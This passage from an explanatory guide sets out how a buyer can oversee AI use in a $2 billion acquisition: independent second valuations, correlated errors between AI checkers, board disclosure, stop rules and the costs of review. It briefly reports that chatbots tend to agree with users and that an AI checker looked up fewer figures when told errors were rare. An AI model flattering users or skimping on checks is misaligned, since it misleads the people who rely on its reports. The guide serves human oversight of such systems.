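A second review can fail even at a firm with good rules. In its January memo, Sullivan & Cromwell advised that qualified lawyers should carefully review everything generative AI produces. In April it apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a court filing with false citations made by AI. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the firm had not followed its own protocols, and *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that a secondary review also failed. The opposing lawyers found the errors, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material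 in court filing*. Alder can't count on the other side to catch its mistakes, because the fund selling Cedar has no reason to point out that Alder is about to overpay.

For the Cedar valuation, Alder could hire a second valuer for a fixed fee, payable whether or not the deal closes. The valuer works from Cedar's accounts without seeing the bank's model, the agent's explanation or the asking price. Before opening the bank's model, the valuer writes a short list of critical tests, such as whether the model deducts all of Cedar's debt. The bankers who wrote the marking criteria for Lau and colleagues used critical items in a similar way. If the model fails any of these tests, it goes back to the bank, however good the rest is.

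### Can a second AI do the checking?

A second AI can check every figure in a large workbook at low cost. But it may share the first AI's underlying model, training data, instructions and source documents. If it also reads the first AI's explanation, it may accept the same bad argument.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 computer programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. If the two models' misses had been independent, they would have found 64%, so r in the formula above was about 0.3. Using a different model seems to help, but two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The experiment was small, and software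 decided which findings matched the planted errors.

Larger studies also find that different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A bank that upgrades both its drafting AI and its checking AI may therefore have fewer errors, but the checking AI may miss a larger share of those that remain.

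Forecasts seem especially hard to check this way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors of three equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8%, compared with about 32% at a correlation of 0.2. These were older models, but the result is a good reason to ask Cedar's sales managers about future demand instead of asking a third AI.

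The checker's instructions matter as well. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. Thirty percent of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the checker the true error rate, none of the 40 finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and nine of the 40 finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Adding a warning that the track record was unverified made little difference. The checker missed a wrong figure only when it had not looked up a line that would have exposed it.

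Alder should therefore give the checking AI a fixed list of figures to look up, without telling it how reliable the first agent is. The checker should come from another developer and see the source documents but not the first agent's reasoning. Ordinary software should run the tests it can, such as whether the balance sheet balances, because its results don't depend on either model's training. A person still has to check the assumptions.

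### Hold a session to argue against the deal

About ten days before final bids, two managers from outside the deal team and one director present the strongest case against buying Cedar. They should have the papers for at least three days and be free to question the bank and the lawyers. They have to describe the most likely ways Alder could lose money and put a figure on each. For example, if they think Cedar's largest customer is about to build its own control systems, they should estimate what Cedar would be worth without that customer.

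AI can help them prepare. The National Law Review article suggests asking it which weaknesses in the negotiating position the other side is likely to exploit, and Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) says that directors are starting to use it to question board materials. Because chatbots often agree with the user, the group should ask for the case on both sides. Irons and colleagues cite research in which such explanations seemed to reduce, but not eliminate, overreliance on AI.

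After the session and before the last round of bidding, the board sets the highest price that Alder will pay, say $2.1 billion. This makes it harder for management to use newly found synergies to justify outbidding a rival that has offered $2.15 billion. Alder can still raise the limit if it learns something new about Cedar, but not just because a rival has bid more.

### Tell the board what AI did and what nobody has verified

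The board paper should include one page on the use of AI. Wilkie and colleagues advise giving directors a clear explanation of how AI supported the due diligence, what checks people performed and what risks remain. For Cedar, the page might say that:

- an AI tool searched 18,000 contracts and could not open 37 of them
- lawyers read 250 contracts in full, including those of the 20 largest customers
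- the second valuation was $140 million lower than the bank's because it assumed slower growth in Asia
- nobody outside Cedar has confirmed its figures for unfilled orders

The last item is probably the most useful to a director. The board can ask for outside confirmation, offer less, or accept the risk knowingly.

Directors should also say how they used AI themselves. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* recommends that managers be open about using AI to prepare board papers, and directors about using it to read them. According to the New Zealand Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026), the judge in the Australian case *ASIC v Bekier* found "nothing objectionable" about AI tools that help with board materials. But the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Using AI on board papers* describes guidance that directors should not let an AI summary replace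 their own review. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, only 8% of respondents said their board had set expectations for human review or accuracy checks of AI output.

### Record the reasons and compare them with the results

The minutes should state why the board approved the purchase and which assumptions it relied on. For example, the board might expect Cedar's sales to grow by 5% a year, the merger to save $30 million a year by the third year, and the ten largest customers to stay. Alder also keeps each version of the valuation, with the name of whoever changed an assumption and the reason. Kobre & Kim's *Managing AI Governance Risks as U.S. Courts Expand Scrutiny of Corporate Decision-Making* advises companies, in light of the Krafton case, to consider possible lawsuits when they decide how long to keep AI records. Alder should make that decision before the deal begins.

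One year and three years after closing, internal audit compares those assumptions with what happened. It should also look at Cedar's competitors, because a recession or boom can affect whether a sales forecast comes true, however carefully it was made. The audit should list every error the reviewers missed and the check that should have caught it.

The list can show where Alder could safely check less. As with the sample of Brook's contracts, finding no errors in 300 summaries would suggest that a tool's error rate is below about 1%. Alder could check 300 summaries in one deal, but it will never value 300 companies, so it should keep checking every valuation.

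### Who does what, and what stops the process

| Step | Prepares | Checks | Approves | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of AI uses and permissions | Head of internal audit | IT security | General counsel | IT security |
| Loading Cedar's documents into a tool | Deal team | Alder's lawyers | General counsel | Head of internal audit |
| Contract review | Junior lawyers with AI | A lawyer who has not seen the AI's conclusions | Law firm partner | General counsel |
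| Valuation | Bank with AI | Second valuer on a fixed fee | Finance chief | Head of internal audit |
| Synergies | Deal team with AI | Managers who must deliver the savings | Finance chief | Head of internal audit |
| Case against the deal | Two outside managers and a director | Finance chief, for facts only | No approval needed | Nobody |
| Board paper | Deal team with AI | Head of internal audit | Chief executive | Any director |
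| Final bid and signing | Deal team and lawyers | General counsel | Board | Board |
| Comparison after closing | Internal audit | Cedar's finance staff, for facts only | Audit committee | Nobody |

A person in the last column can pause the step for two working days, after which the chair of the board decides whether to go on. The right to pause should be easy to use, and nobody should need to prove that something is wrong before using it. The process must stop if:

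- Alder's lawyers cannot confirm that the NDA allows the use of a tool
- an agent reads, changes or sends anything outside its permissions, even if the result looks harmless
- the valuation fails a critical test
- nobody can explain why the two valuations differ
- a lawyer has not read one of the contracts that Alder chose for full reading
- somebody changes an important assumption after the check, or the supplier changes the AI model
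- a reviewer did not get the agreed time or documents

Professional analysts typically disagree by about 25%, so a large difference between the valuations is not in itself a reason to stop. Alder should worry only if nobody can trace the difference to particular assumptions.

### What is compulsory and what is only prudent

| Basis | Parts of the procedure |
|---|---|
| A rule or contract requires it | Directors inform themselves before they vote. Alder keeps to the NDA. The bank's broker-dealer supervises its deal work. Lawyers check AI output and protect confidential information. |
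| Experiments support it | Reviewers see source passages before AI explanations and form their own view first. A checking AI works through a fixed list and, on weaker evidence, comes from another developer. |
| People with experience judge it prudent | Alder ranks its AI uses, names owners, gives people the right to stop a step, argues against the deal, tells the board about AI, and compares forecasts with results. |

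Law firms and directors' institutes recommend several of the steps in the last row, but nobody seems to have tested whether companies that follow them make better acquisitions. None of the experiments behind the middle row took place in a live deal.

### Does review cancel the savings?

Review uses up much of the time AI saves. Lijo examined GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes. If the expert reviews every draft and accepts them all, the work goes 3.6 times as fast as without AI. If the expert redoes 61% of the drafts from scratch, it goes only 1.12 times as fast. With a better model, the expert redoes fewer drafts, but the work can't go more than 3.7 times as fast while review still takes 109 minutes.

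So review doesn't cancel the savings in this test, though it can come close. Skipping review can lose more time than doing it. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but 60.0% of their answers were right, compared with 84.5% without AI. GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to find and correct. Correcting the price of Cedar after closing would take far longer.

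For a $2 billion purchase, a second reviewer can be a good investment. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI's work contains an error that would cost Alder $40 million. With one reviewer who catches 70% of such errors, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.3 × $40 million, or $2.4 million. An equally good and independent second reviewer reduces it to $720,000, a saving of about $1.7 million. That is far more than the fee of a second valuer who charges $300,000, but there is no saving if the valuer reads the bank's explanation first and misses the same errors as the first reviewer.

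The objection about speed is more serious. If Cedar is worth $60 million more to Alder than the price, and a slower bid lowers Alder's chance of winning by five percentage points, the delay costs Alder $3 million on average. That is more than the second reviewer saves. The second valuer should therefore work at the same time as the bank. Comparing the two valuations, holding the session to argue against the deal and checking the board paper might then add four days to a six-week process.

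Alder would save little of that time by checking facts with AI explanations instead of source passages. At the speeds Irons and colleagues measured, checking 400 facts would take 2.8 hours with explanations and 3.7 hours with passages, and reviewers using explanations would catch about half as many errors. Contracts take longer to read than the science news in that study, but two reviewers can divide the list.

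If the fund brings the deadline forward to two weeks, Alder can drop the low-ranked uses of AI and put its reviewers on the valuation and the largest contracts. It can also offer less, or ask for stronger representations to cover what it had no time to check. If the fund refuses these terms and a critical test is still unfinished on the last day, Alder should not bid.
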